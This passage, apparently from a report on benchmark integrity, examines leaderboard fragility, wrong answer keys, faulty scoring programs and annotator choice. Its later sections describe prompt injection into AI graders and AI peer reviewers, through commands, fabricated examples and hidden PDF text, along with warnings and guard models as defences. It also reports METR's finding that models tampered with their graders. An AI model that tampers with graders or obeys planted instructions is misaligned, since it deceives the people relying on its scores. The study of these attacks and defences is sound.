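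With dozens of systems, the effect of a vote depends partly on how surprising the result was. The surprise is y_n − p_n, where y_n is 1 if the first system in vote n won and 0 if it lost, and p_n is the model's predicted probability that it would win. If the first system's strength exceeds the second's by 3, it should win about 95% of the time. A win then gives a surprise of 0.05 and a loss gives −0.95, so the upset pulls on the fitted strengths about 20 times as hard.

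The effect of deleting a vote also depends on how much other evidence there is. Each vote contributes p_n(1 − p_n) units of information, which is 0.25 for two equal systems. If A has 1,000 votes against equal opponents, the total is 250. Holding the other strengths fixed, deleting one of A's losses to an equal opponent raises its strength by about 0.5/250, or 0.002. Deleting a loss to a much weaker opponent raises it by nearly 0.004. Even a change this small can swap the top two systems if they are almost tied.

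An influence score combines surprise and evidence in one number. Give every vote a weight w_n, normally 1, so that setting it to 0 deletes the vote. The influence of vote n on the gap between A and B is the rate at which the gap changes with that weight:

I_n = ∂(ξ_A − ξ_B)/∂w_n = (y_n − p_n) (e_A − e_B)ᵀ H⁻¹ x_n.

Here x_n is a list with 1 for the first system in the vote, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others. Similarly, e_A − e_B has 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for the others. H is a matrix that adds up the information from all the votes. Its inverse, H⁻¹, spreads the effect of each vote through the network of matchups, so a vote between A and a third system can change A's lead over B.

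Deleting vote n changes the gap by roughly −I_n. Reversing the vote is equivalent to deleting it and adding the opposite result. If the two systems are equally strong, reversing a vote therefore moves the gap about twice as far as deleting it. If the vote was an upset, the two changes have nearly the same effect, because the expected result that replaces it has little influence on the gap.

Influence scores make it practical to search for two votes whose removal would change the ranking. There are about 1.65 billion ways to choose two votes from 57,477, and an exhaustive search would have to refit the model for each. Broderick and colleagues developed a faster method for statistical analyses in general. It fits the model once, calculates and sorts every influence score, and removes the data points that most strongly support the current conclusion. A second fit then shows whether the conclusion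 actually changes.

### How few votes can decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied this method to pairwise leaderboards in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*. In one dataset of 57,477 votes from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, deleting two votes changed the top-ranked model.

The two leading models were both versions of GPT-4. In each deleted vote, the second-placed version had lost to a far weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on a request for programming project ideas. The formula picks out upsets of this kind. When the researchers showed the responses to a newer model, GPT-5.1, it chose the GPT-4 response both times as the one a typical user would have preferred.

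Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to reversed and added votes. On the same Chatbot Arena data, they changed which model ranked first by either reversing three votes, deleting five or adding nine. The table shows how many votes changed first place on five leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Total votes | Reversed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Deleted (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Deleted (Huang and colleagues) |
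|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI grader | 49,938 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | about 29,850 | 25 | 50 | 28 |
| WebDev Arena (building websites) | 10,501 | 12 | 179 | 18 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 46 | 92 | 92 |

The two groups' deletion counts sometimes differ widely, most of all on WebDev Arena. In each case, the researchers refitted the model to confirm that deleting that many votes could change the ranking, but a smaller set might also be enough. Huang and colleagues point out that their method can miss votes that have a large effect together but little effect separately. A leaderboard that passes such a check may therefore still be fragile.

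MT-Bench's ranking was much harder to overturn. It took reversing 46 votes, or 1.4% of the data, compared with 0.005% for Chatbot Arena. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators may explain this. MT-Bench also compares only six models, while the Chatbot Arena data covers 64, so near-ties at the top may be less likely. Replacing people with an AI grader did not make rankings consistently easier or harder to overturn.

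The effect on a ranking depends heavily on which votes are changed. When Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, about 575 of them, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials, and on every other dataset it stayed the same in all 100. Looking at the whole ranking, Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that reversing 30 well-chosen votes changed the order of roughly 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models, while reversing 30 random votes had almost no effect.

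Confidence intervals offer some protection on these leaderboards. Oyarhoseini and colleagues took one nearly tied pair of neighbouring models on each leaderboard and counted the changes needed to swap them. Moving the lower model so far ahead that the two confidence intervals no longer overlapped took about 13 times as many changes on average. For the models ranked 22nd and 23rd on Chatbot Arena, the number of reversed votes needed rose from one to 12.

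Huang and colleagues ran a comparable test for first place, where the 13-fold figure does not apply. They used a ranking rule that lets models share a place when their intervals overlap. Under this rule, changing which models were in first place required deleting 29 votes instead of two, which is still only 0.05% of the total.

### What the attacker would need to know

These counts apply to an attacker with far more knowledge and access than most would have. The researchers worked with complete, fixed datasets that named the models in every vote. Their calculation takes under three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes. But on a live site new votes keep arriving, so an attacker has to guess what the margin will be when the operator next publishes the ranking.

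Deleting or reversing other people's votes also requires access to the operator's records. An ordinary visitor can only add votes and usually cannot choose which models appear, so practical attacks need more votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues simulated an attacker who could not choose the pairs of models but knew which models were in each pair. Moving a chosen model across a nearby boundary in the ranking took about 74 votes on average, compared with 92 for an earlier rigging method.

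Close contests are also fragile without any attacker. Deleting two votes was enough to overturn the lead on Chatbot Arena. When Huang and colleagues first removed every matchup involving the second-placed model, which left the leader with a more distant rival, it took 38. When they removed the second- to fifth-placed models, it took 63. The same method changed the top team in a basketball ranking by deleting 17 of 109,892 games, which does not suggest that anyone rigged the games.

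When two votes decide which of two nearly identical models ranks first, a buyer who picks the wrong one loses very little, but the developer that can advertise first place may gain much more. Curators can use the same influence scores to decide which votes to inspect first.

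## Wrong answer keys and faulty scoring tests

An attacker who can edit an answer key doesn't need to change the questions. Changing the key in the train example from 85 minutes to 95 takes a mark from every system that chose 85 and gives one to any system that chose 95. Systems that chose either of the other two options score zero under both keys. Because a false key penalises every correct response but rewards only the systems that give the same wrong answer, the attacker has to choose that answer as carefully as the question.

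### Random errors and chosen ones

Suppose A answers 240 of the buyer's 300 multiple-choice questions correctly and B answers 234. A careless typist then enters a random wrong option in the answer key for 30 randomly chosen questions. A loses the marks for the roughly 24 of these it answered correctly. It got the other six wrong, and since each question has three wrong options, about two of those six answers match the new key. A's expected score falls to 218 and B's, by the same reasoning, to 212.8.

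More generally, if a system answers a share p of four-option questions correctly and a share ρ of the keys are wrong at random, its expected score is

(1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p)/3.

The first term counts correct answers to questions with sound keys, and the second counts wrong answers that happen to match a wrong key. This assumes that a system's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options. Subtracting B's score from A's gives

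(1 − 4ρ/3)(p_A − p_B),

so with 10% of the keys wrong, A keeps about 87% of its lead. If the questions ask for a number or a phrase instead, accidental matches are rare and A keeps about 90%.

An attacker who has seen both systems' responses can instead enter B's answer as the key on questions that only A got right. Four such entries are enough to put B ahead.

| Answer key | A's marks | B's marks | A's lead |
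|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 240 | 234 | 6 |
| 30 keys wrong at random (expected marks) | 218 | 212.8 | 5.2 |
| 4 keys chosen by the attacker | 236 | 238 | −2 |

The attacker's key is still almost 99% correct, so a curator who judged it by its error rate would prefer it to the typist's.

Honest errors fall somewhere between these two cases. They aren't aimed at anyone, but they aren't random either, because a system may share the question writer's misconception. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Humanity's Last Exam about speculative decoding, a technique in which a "draft" model proposes text and a "target" model accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the target accepts if the same model plays both roles. In theory the acceptance rate is exactly 1, but the answer key put it below 1 because hardware can round the two models' calculations slightly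 differently. As a result, systems lost the mark for reasoning from the theory and gained it for making the question writer's mistake.

### How long honest errors have survived

There is no confirmed case of a planted answer key, so accidental errors in answer keys are the best available guide to how long one might last. Zhai and colleagues cite earlier work, including a study by Gema and others, that linked annotation errors in large benchmarks to changes in model rankings.

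Even a short exam can contain wrong keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models on several statistics exams and checked every multiple-choice question for which at most one model's answer matched the key. It found two wrong keys in a high-school exam with 25 such questions, and none in the introductory college and doctoral exams checked the same way. This check can catch a wrong key that differs from nearly every model's answer, but it would miss one that an attacker had copied from a mistake several models share.

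#### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues ran a bounty programme for reporting errors in Humanity's Last Exam until 21 March 2025, and removed every error that the public had correctly flagged by then. Any error later reviewers found had therefore survived both the expert review and this public check.

In July 2025, Ríos reported in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* on a check of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, did the check with one of its tools and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

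Phan and colleagues' lower estimate for similar subjects depended on how many experts had to disagree with an answer before it counted as wrong. A contributor accused of planting a false answer could probably find an expert to defend it.

The organisers' main article, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), appeared in *Nature* on 29 January 2026. The following month, Zhai and colleagues published a review of the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, and several language models each attempted the question eight times. The team's own experts weighed this evidence and accepted an item unchanged only if both the question and the answer seemed sound. If a flawed item looked repairable, two independent groups of experts proposed corrections and a final reviewer settled the wording.

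Only 668 of the 2,500 items passed unchanged. The team repaired 1,143 and left 689 marked as uncertain. Many of the repairs concerned the explanation, which doesn't affect the score, so the 46% repair rate is not the rate of false answer keys. About half the items that failed the first stage still had valid answers. When the team classified a fault in an answer, the answer was usually incorrect rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted.

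The repairs also make it possible to test whether wrong keys shrink the differences between systems. If the errors had been random, fixing them should have widened the gaps. Zhai and colleagues tested seven models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, running each model five times. Every model gained between 7 and 12 percentage points and the order stayed the same, but the leader's margins narrowed. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 7.1 points on the original exam and by 4.9 on the repaired one.

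The ranking did change on the items whose question or answer the team had revised. GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first as its accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Some models may have seen the published answers in training and reproduced the false ones, which would have given them an advantage until the team made its corrections. This is only a guess. The team also reworded some questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correcting the answer keys.

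The people who repair a test must be trusted as much as those who write it, because a dishonest repairer could correct the errors that hurt a favoured system and leave the ones that help it. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models took part in the comparison. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained between eight and nine points, about as much as the others, so the results show no sign of favouritism.

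#### FrontierMath

FrontierMath's mathematics problems can take a specialist hours or days to solve. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, a second mathematician reviewed each problem without knowing who had written it. A further check of 35 problems found two wrong reference answers and six missing assumptions. ValueTheMarkets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* gives the original estimated error rate as 7% to 10%.

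The true error rate was several times higher. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After human review, it released a second version on 12 June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

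The benchmark launched in November 2024, so some of these errors probably lasted about 19 months. Scores rose after the corrections but rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors may have lasted longer because Epoch AI has kept all but 12 of the problems secret.

#### Error rates and intent

None of these reviewers reports sabotage, and a high error rate isn't evidence of it, because honest people make many mistakes when writing research-level questions. But planted errors would be harder to notice among so many honest ones. Six more false answers among FrontierMath's original 350 problems would have raised the share with errors from 42% to less than 44%.

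Honest errors are an imperfect guide to how long planted ones would last. An attacker can write a persuasive explanation for a false answer, which might help it last longer. But an attacker who plants several answers that all favour one system leaves a pattern that honest mistakes are less likely to produce. These reviews would probably have missed such a pattern, because the reviewers checked whether each item was correct without asking which system its errors favoured.

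### Scoring programs as answer keys

When a task has many correct solutions, a test program takes the place of an answer key, and it can be wrong in more ways. It can reject a correct solution, accept a faulty one, or do both.

SWE-bench Verified shows how easily the first kind of fault gets through. In each of its 500 tasks, a model must fix a problem in an open-source software project. The scoring program runs tests that came with the project's own fix, and the model doesn't see them. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove those with unfair tests or unclear instructions.

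OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the benchmark, on which the best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tests. It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

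They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One task in a code-checking tool could be solved in many ways, but the tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", which the instructions never mentioned. A correct solution with a different function name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the instructions hadn't requested. One came from a fix for three separate bugs in a mathematics library, but the instructions described only one of them.
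- The other 5.1% had various faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model had often failed, where faulty tests are likely to be concentrated. It amounts to 82 tasks, so the benchmark-wide rate would be about 16% even if all 362 unaudited tasks were sound. These faults remained 18 months after a review meant to remove them.

Over-strict tests can also reward leakage when only a system with inside knowledge can pass them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the instructions. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the instructions didn't clearly call for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the software's release history.

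OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after finding similar problems there. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks in detail, and a researcher made the final decisions, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Neither group gave the unflagged tasks the same scrutiny, so both figures may be too low.

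Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, dates this second audit to July 2026 and points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit. A buyer therefore can't check OpenAI's judgement or recalculate the scores with the broken tasks removed.

#### High scores without solving the tasks

Tests that accept faulty work are more useful to someone who wants to raise a score. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, April 2026) describes an exploit program that Hao Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, ran on eight benchmarks for AI agents. Without solving a single task, the program scored 100% on five of them, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs.

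The Berkeley researchers attribute this mainly to poor isolation between the agent and the software that scores it. The buyer would have the same problem if a system's code ran on the same machine as the test program and could alter the recorded result. The score could then be wrong even if the answer key were correct.

The experiment shows that a system could earn a near-perfect score without doing the work, but it doesn't show that any published score was earned this way. However, there is evidence that ordinary models look for such gaps. Buntz cites a 2025 finding by the evaluation organisation METR that models including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tampered with their graders. On some tasks where the models could see the scoring code, they did so in every run.

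These gaps also create a borderline case for the definition of poisoning. A curator who finds a gap and tells only a favoured developer can produce a false result without changing the dataset.

#### A weak test by accident or by design

Scoring programs often have accidental weaknesses. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* lists one benchmark that an agent could pass by doing nothing or by listing every possible answer. Others had unreliable text matching, outdated reference solutions, or too few random inputs to expose faulty code.

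A deliberate weakness could look exactly like an accidental one. Suppose the test program for the buyer's journey-time task tries three daytime journeys and none past midnight. The curator may not have thought of overnight trains. But an attacker who knows that B's functions fail at midnight and A's don't might leave out that case on purpose. If the attacker weakens the tests for 11 tasks in this way, B's score rises from 390 to 401, and B overtakes A, which scores 400.

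These 11 changes only add marks for B, because A's correct functions still pass. To take a mark from A, the test program would have to count a wrong result as correct, for example that the journey from 23:50 to 00:10 lasts minus 1,420 minutes. Anyone who read the program would notice that. Leaving out a case is less effective than a false key, but it leaves nothing incorrect in the program.

OpenAI's second audit suggests that reviewers also find it hard to agree on such omissions. Its two groups of reviewers differed most on tests that checked too little. This was the engineers' most common diagnosis for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents.

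A test program's origin can sometimes show whether a fault in it was deliberate. The over-strict test in the code-checking tool has an innocent explanation, because it came with the project's own fix and was written to check that one change, not to grade other people's solutions. If the original project had tested journeys past midnight and the benchmark's version did not, the curator would have to explain who removed the case and why. The reason might still be innocent, such as the test running too slowly.

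### When annotators supply the answer

For many written responses, the only answer key is the opinion of the people hired to compare them. Whoever chooses those people can bias the result without anyone entering a false label.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured how much this choice matters. Its main dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two subject experts. The experts disagreed with each other about half the time, so Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. Even on these clearer cases, the two groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time, counting ties, and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. On a smaller set of comparisons from MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and outside experts chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

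Most of this disagreement cancelled out in the totals. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the six models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points (standard deviation 1.9) and did not change their ranking.

Jha shows that this stability depended on how far apart the models were. A model overtakes the one above it if the switch raises its win rate, relative to the other's, by more than the gap between them. This relative change has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so two models 4.3 points apart have about a 5% chance of trading places. One pair in the ranking was only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of trading places, but did not. With more models in the same range of win rates, the gaps shrink and a change somewhere in the ranking becomes almost certain.

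| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one model changes place |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |
| 50 | 0.4 points | almost 100% |

The figures for larger rankings are extrapolated on the assumption that the models are evenly spaced and that changing annotators affects each one independently. Jha had only six models to check this with. Jha expects the real chances to be higher, because models on large leaderboards tend to cluster more closely.

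How split votes are resolved can also affect model rankings. Jha tried five methods on MultiPref, and four left the ranking unchanged. The fifth, which prioritized the first response in a pair, then a tie, then the second response, changed the rank of four of the six models.

The choice of annotators also affects how reliable an AI grader appears. Jha tested three language models as graders, and each agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A company could therefore advertise higher agreement with human judges by comparing its grader with crowdworkers rather than experts.

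Jha's study involves no dishonest annotators, and the labels that favour one model over another may all be sincere. But a curator could collect labels from both groups and publish only the ranking that suits a chosen system. Outsiders could detect this only if the curator released every annotator's labels, and Jha found that two of the four datasets considered could not support such a comparison.

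## Instructions hidden in the work being graded

A person who can't change the answer key or choose the annotators may still be able to influence an AI grader by prompt injection, which here means putting an instruction to the grader in the work it marks. That work may be a student's essay, a scientific paper or a written explanation that the buyer asked a system to give.

### Why a grader follows text in the work it marks

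The grader receives the evaluator's instructions and the work as one stretch of text, and nothing in that text enforces the instructions' greater authority. Developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions, but this works only some of the time. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because that design cannot reliably tell an operator's instructions from a user's request or outside material.

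The order of the prompt can make this worse. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, tested graders with a template that presents the question, the student's answer, the reference answer and the rubric, in that order. If a student's answer claims that the evaluator has changed the rubric, the grader reads that claim before it reads the real rubric.

The same researchers measured attention, the weights with which a model draws on earlier parts of its prompt, in Qwen3-4B, a small model. With an ordinary answer, each sentence of the rubric received a weight between 0.005 and 0.015. When they added an instruction to the answer, the rubric's weight fell by about 0.001, five times the drop elsewhere in the prompt. The planted instruction also received more attention than the rubric. Attention is only a rough guide to what determines a model's output,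 but the result is consistent with the planted text competing with the evaluator's.

### What attackers write and how they hide it

The simplest planted text is a command or a false announcement. It may instruct the grader to give full marks or to act as a lenient teacher, or it may claim that the evaluator has changed the question, the rubric or the correct answer. Such text doesn't depend on the subject, so a student can prepare one passage before an exam and paste it into every answer.

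An attacker can also have a language model write the passage. The model drafts a version, attaches it to some practice answers, and tries to improve it based on the marks a grader gives them.

Another method adds fabricated grading examples to any that the evaluator has supplied. In these, poor answers receive full marks and glowing explanations, so the grader can pick up a false standard without reading any command. (Some attacks on graders use neither instructions nor examples, and work through the style of the response alone.)

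An attacker needs to hide an instruction only if a person, as well as software, will read the work. Scientific papers usually circulate as PDF files, which store characters separately from their appearance on the page. An author can therefore write an instruction in white on white, or in type too small to notice, and software can still read it. A more elaborate method alters a font so that the page shows a harmless phrase while the file contains the instruction.

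Whether a grader receives the hidden passage depends on the software that opens the file. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested several common tools on white and tiny text. ChatGPT and two programs that extract the text stored in a PDF passed it on. Google's Gemini website did not, apparently because it works from an image of each page. A text-recognition program that Keuper gave page images did not pass it on either.

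Reading pages as images is therefore an easy defence against invisible text, though Keuper expects slightly more elaborate methods to get past it. Collu and colleagues add that recognising text from images introduces errors. They also found that switching to different software alone does not protect against planted instructions, which still worked when they uploaded altered papers to ChatPDF, a service that reads PDFs in its own way.

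### Student answers

Li and colleagues wanted to know what an ordinary student could achieve. Their attacker submits each answer once, never sees the rubric, doesn't know which model is grading, and adds the same passage to every answer. The researchers collected 30 questions, each with 100 real student responses, from college classes on artificial intelligence, essay-writing in grades 7 to 10, and school chemistry and earth science. Five language models each graded every answer five times.

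The researchers tried hand-written commands, passages that a language model had refined, and sets of 32 fabricated examples. They counted any rise in the mark as a success, and on average 56.9% of attempts succeeded. That figure includes some small gains. Fabricated examples raised GPT-5-mini's marks for 92% of the essays, but the average gain was 13% of the scale, or about 0.4 of a mark out of three. Random variation between two gradings can also count as a success, so the average gain is the better measure of harm.

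They then tested two defences, a warning in the grader's prompt and a separate guard model that screens each answer for planted instructions before it reaches the grader. The table shows the average gain as a percentage of the full scale, with the four question sets weighted equally. The guard model shown is PIGuard, the better of the two guard models whose results the researchers summarise.

| AI grader | Commands, no defence | Commands, with warning | Commands, with guard | Fabricated examples, with warning | Fabricated examples, with guard |
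|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −2 | −3 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21 | 4 | 1 | 40 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 | 11 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43 | 32 | 5 | 21 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 55 | 2 | 30 | 5 |

Llama-3.1-8B gave a higher mark to every answer that contained a command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for fewer than one in ten, and its average mark for these answers fell slightly, so a student who tried this would probably have gained nothing. But fabricated examples raised between 20% and 72% of Claude's marks, depending on the subject, so a grader that resists commands can evidently still learn a false standard from examples.

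Passages refined by a language model did worse than the hand-written ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of useful feedback, since an attacker who sees only a mark can tell that a passage failed but not why. A school that returns only marks therefore makes this attack harder, but it also deprives honest students of comments.

#### Warnings and guard models

One warning came before the student's answer and told the grader to treat everything between two markers as material to assess, never as instructions. Another came after the answer and listed common tricks to ignore. A third came at the end of the prompt and restated which rubric was valid. In Qwen3-4B, the warning before the answer cut attention to the planted command by about 55%, compared with 28% and 32% for the other two. The grader had already read the command when it reached the later warnings, which may be why they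 had less effect.

Warnings changed the marks of honest answers by less than 1%, but they did not reliably stop attacks. For most of the graders, more than 30% of attacks still succeeded. Fabricated examples raised the marks Qwen3-4B gave by 43% of the scale without a warning and by 40% with one.

PIGuard detected 94% of the hand-written commands, 88% of the refined passages and 78% of the fabricated examples. In the tests with hand-written commands, it wrongly flagged fewer than one in 200 honest answers. A second guard, OSS-Guard, detected 96% of the hand-written commands but only 7% of the refined passages and 3% of the fabricated examples, so a school that tested it only on hand-written commands would have overestimated it.

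The gains in the table for PIGuard are also somewhat optimistic, because Li and colleagues assumed that every flagged answer would get the mark it had earned before the attack. In practice, someone would have to remove the planted text and have the answer marked again.

The researchers also noticed that graders sometimes explained a raised mark by mentioning the "updated" instruction they had followed. They based a further check on this, in which a guard model reads the grader's explanation before the school releases the mark. A school can run this check only if it stores the explanations.

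#### National essays in Estonia

Estonia plans to move its school-leaving exams onto computers, which would make automated marking practical on a national scale. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) studied 1,545 essays from 9th- and 12th-grade trial exams, each marked by two people. They gave OpenAI and Google models the official rubric, which has nine criteria worth up to three points each. They found that the models agreed with the human markers about as closely as the human markers agreed with each other.

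The models were also easy to mislead. With an unprotected prompt, planted instructions raised the mark by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, or 24% of the scale. Li and colleagues measured almost the same gain for commands with GPT-5-mini.

A second marker might not catch this. In the 12th-grade exam, the final mark is the average of two people's marks, and a third person reads the essay if the two differ by more than 30%. If an AI grader replaced one of the two markers, and the 30% refers to the full scale, a gain of 6.43 points would often leave the two marks within the threshold, and the student would keep about 3.2 points after averaging. The remaining human marker would see any instruction in plain view and could report it.

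European Union law treats systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. Karjus and colleagues therefore propose that teachers or trained assessors keep responsibility for the final mark and use the AI's mark as advice. This oversight protects against planted instructions only if the assessors read the essays.

### Hidden prompts in scientific papers

Academic journals and conferences ask researchers to review papers before accepting them, and many reviewers now use language models, with or without permission. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that some authors had hidden instructions to these models in their preprints, which are papers posted online before formal publication. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical wording of such instructions and found 18 such papers on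 the preprint site arXiv, one more than the newspaper had reported.

Ten of the papers asked for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three gave a detailed outline of the desired review, with major strengths to praise and a few trivial faults to mention. These are probably the hardest for an editor to spot, because the resulting review would seem to weigh both sides.

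Lin found no examples on four other preprint sites or in published papers. But the 18 are a minimum. Authors could add an instruction to the version they send to a conference, which the public doesn't see, and delete it before posting the paper online. Searches for typical wording would also miss instructions phrased differently.

Some of the authors admitted that the practice was inappropriate, and one planned to withdraw a paper. Another defended it as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. The defence has some basis, because many publishers ban such use. Of the top 100 medical journals, 46% prohibited AI in peer review and another 32% limited it. But as Lin points out, an author who only wanted to expose a reviewer could have hidden a harmless and recognisable instruction, such as one to review a completely different paper. The instructions in all 18 papers instead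 requested something that would benefit the papers' authors.

Lin still does not accuse all the authors of deliberate fraud. Many of the passages were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another, perhaps without much thought. Lin classes hiding such passages as a questionable research practice, a category less serious than fabrication or plagiarism.

#### Whether the hidden prompts worked

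The prompts in these papers may have achieved very little. Collu and colleagues first put one of them into two papers that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had rejected. They then asked GPT-4o for a review and a rating from 1 to 10. Over five attempts, one paper's average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 and the other's stayed at 8. The reviews still listed weaknesses, even though the hidden text included an instruction not to. The researchers then inserted five prompts from the real preprints into the same two papers, with four ways of asking for a review and ten repetitions of each, and found no measurable effect.

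Prompts that the researchers designed themselves did work. With OpenAI's o3, the more effective of the two raised the average rating of the same papers from 6.4 to 9.4. The prompts in the 18 preprints seem to have been poorly worded attempts at a workable idea.

Keuper's results look very different at first. Keuper asked ten language models to review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024, once with no planted text, once with a short passage praising the paper and asking for high scores, and once with a passage doing the opposite. A rating of "borderline accept" or better counted as acceptance. The table gives the acceptance rates for seven of the models. The human reviewers rated these papers favourably 43% of the time.

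| Model | No planted text | Planted praise | Planted criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |

Planted praise produced acceptance rates of up to 100%, but most of the models accepted almost as many papers without it. Keuper's summary mentions acceptance rates above 95% without planted text "in many models", but only two of the ten exceeded 95%, and two more reached 94%. For five of the seven models in the table, planting praise would have raised the acceptance rate by six percentage points or less. GPT-5-mini is the exception, because it was the only model whose ratings without planted text were anywhere near the human ones.

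The column for planted criticism shows how much the planted text controlled the models' decisions. No author would plant criticism in their own paper, but doing so reduced acceptance to zero for five models that had otherwise accepted most papers, so leniency can't explain the results.

The other three models, versions of DeepSeek-R1, Llama and Qwen, accepted few papers and barely reacted to either passage. They also gave ratings that don't exist on ICLR's scale in 56% to 70% of their reviews. Keuper suggests that a model's ability to follow instructions precisely may make it vulnerable, in which case these models were safe only because they were poor at the task.

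Differences between the two experiments explain much of their apparent conflict. GPT-4o already rated both papers in Collu and colleagues' experiment at 8 or more, so there was little room for improvement. Keuper also placed the passage directly in the model's prompt, ahead of the paper's text, whereas Collu and colleagues hid theirs inside a PDF. The passages were also worded differently, and later work suggests that wording is very important.

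#### How newer models respond

Li, Xiong and colleagues (May 2026) ran a larger test in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, using 12 models and 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another major machine-learning conference. They altered a font so that a person would see something like a copyright notice where the file contained a blunt order to review the paper favourably. Among papers that a model had rated below 8 out of 10 without the order, they counted how many got a higher rating with it and how many reached 8.

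GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, raised its rating for 68% of these papers, and almost all of them reached 8. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, raised it for 9.5%, and fewer than 2% reached 8. Claude Haiku 4.5 was similarly resistant. But not all recent models were resistant. Gemini 3 Flash raised its rating for 76% of the papers, about the same as its predecessor, and so did Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google released in the same month as the study. Developers have since released stronger models, and these results may not hold for them.

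A model that resists one planted passage also won't necessarily resist another. GPT-5-mini appears in three of these experiments. In the test by Li, Xiong and colleagues, it raised its rating for only 10% to 20% of papers, depending on the conference. In Keuper's test, it went from accepting 54% of papers to accepting all of them. When Li, Filippov and colleagues added hand-written commands to student answers, it raised 77% of the marks. Perhaps developers have trained their models to ignore the best-known commands but not politer requests or false announcements about the rubric. This is only a guess, because the set-ups differ in other ways too.

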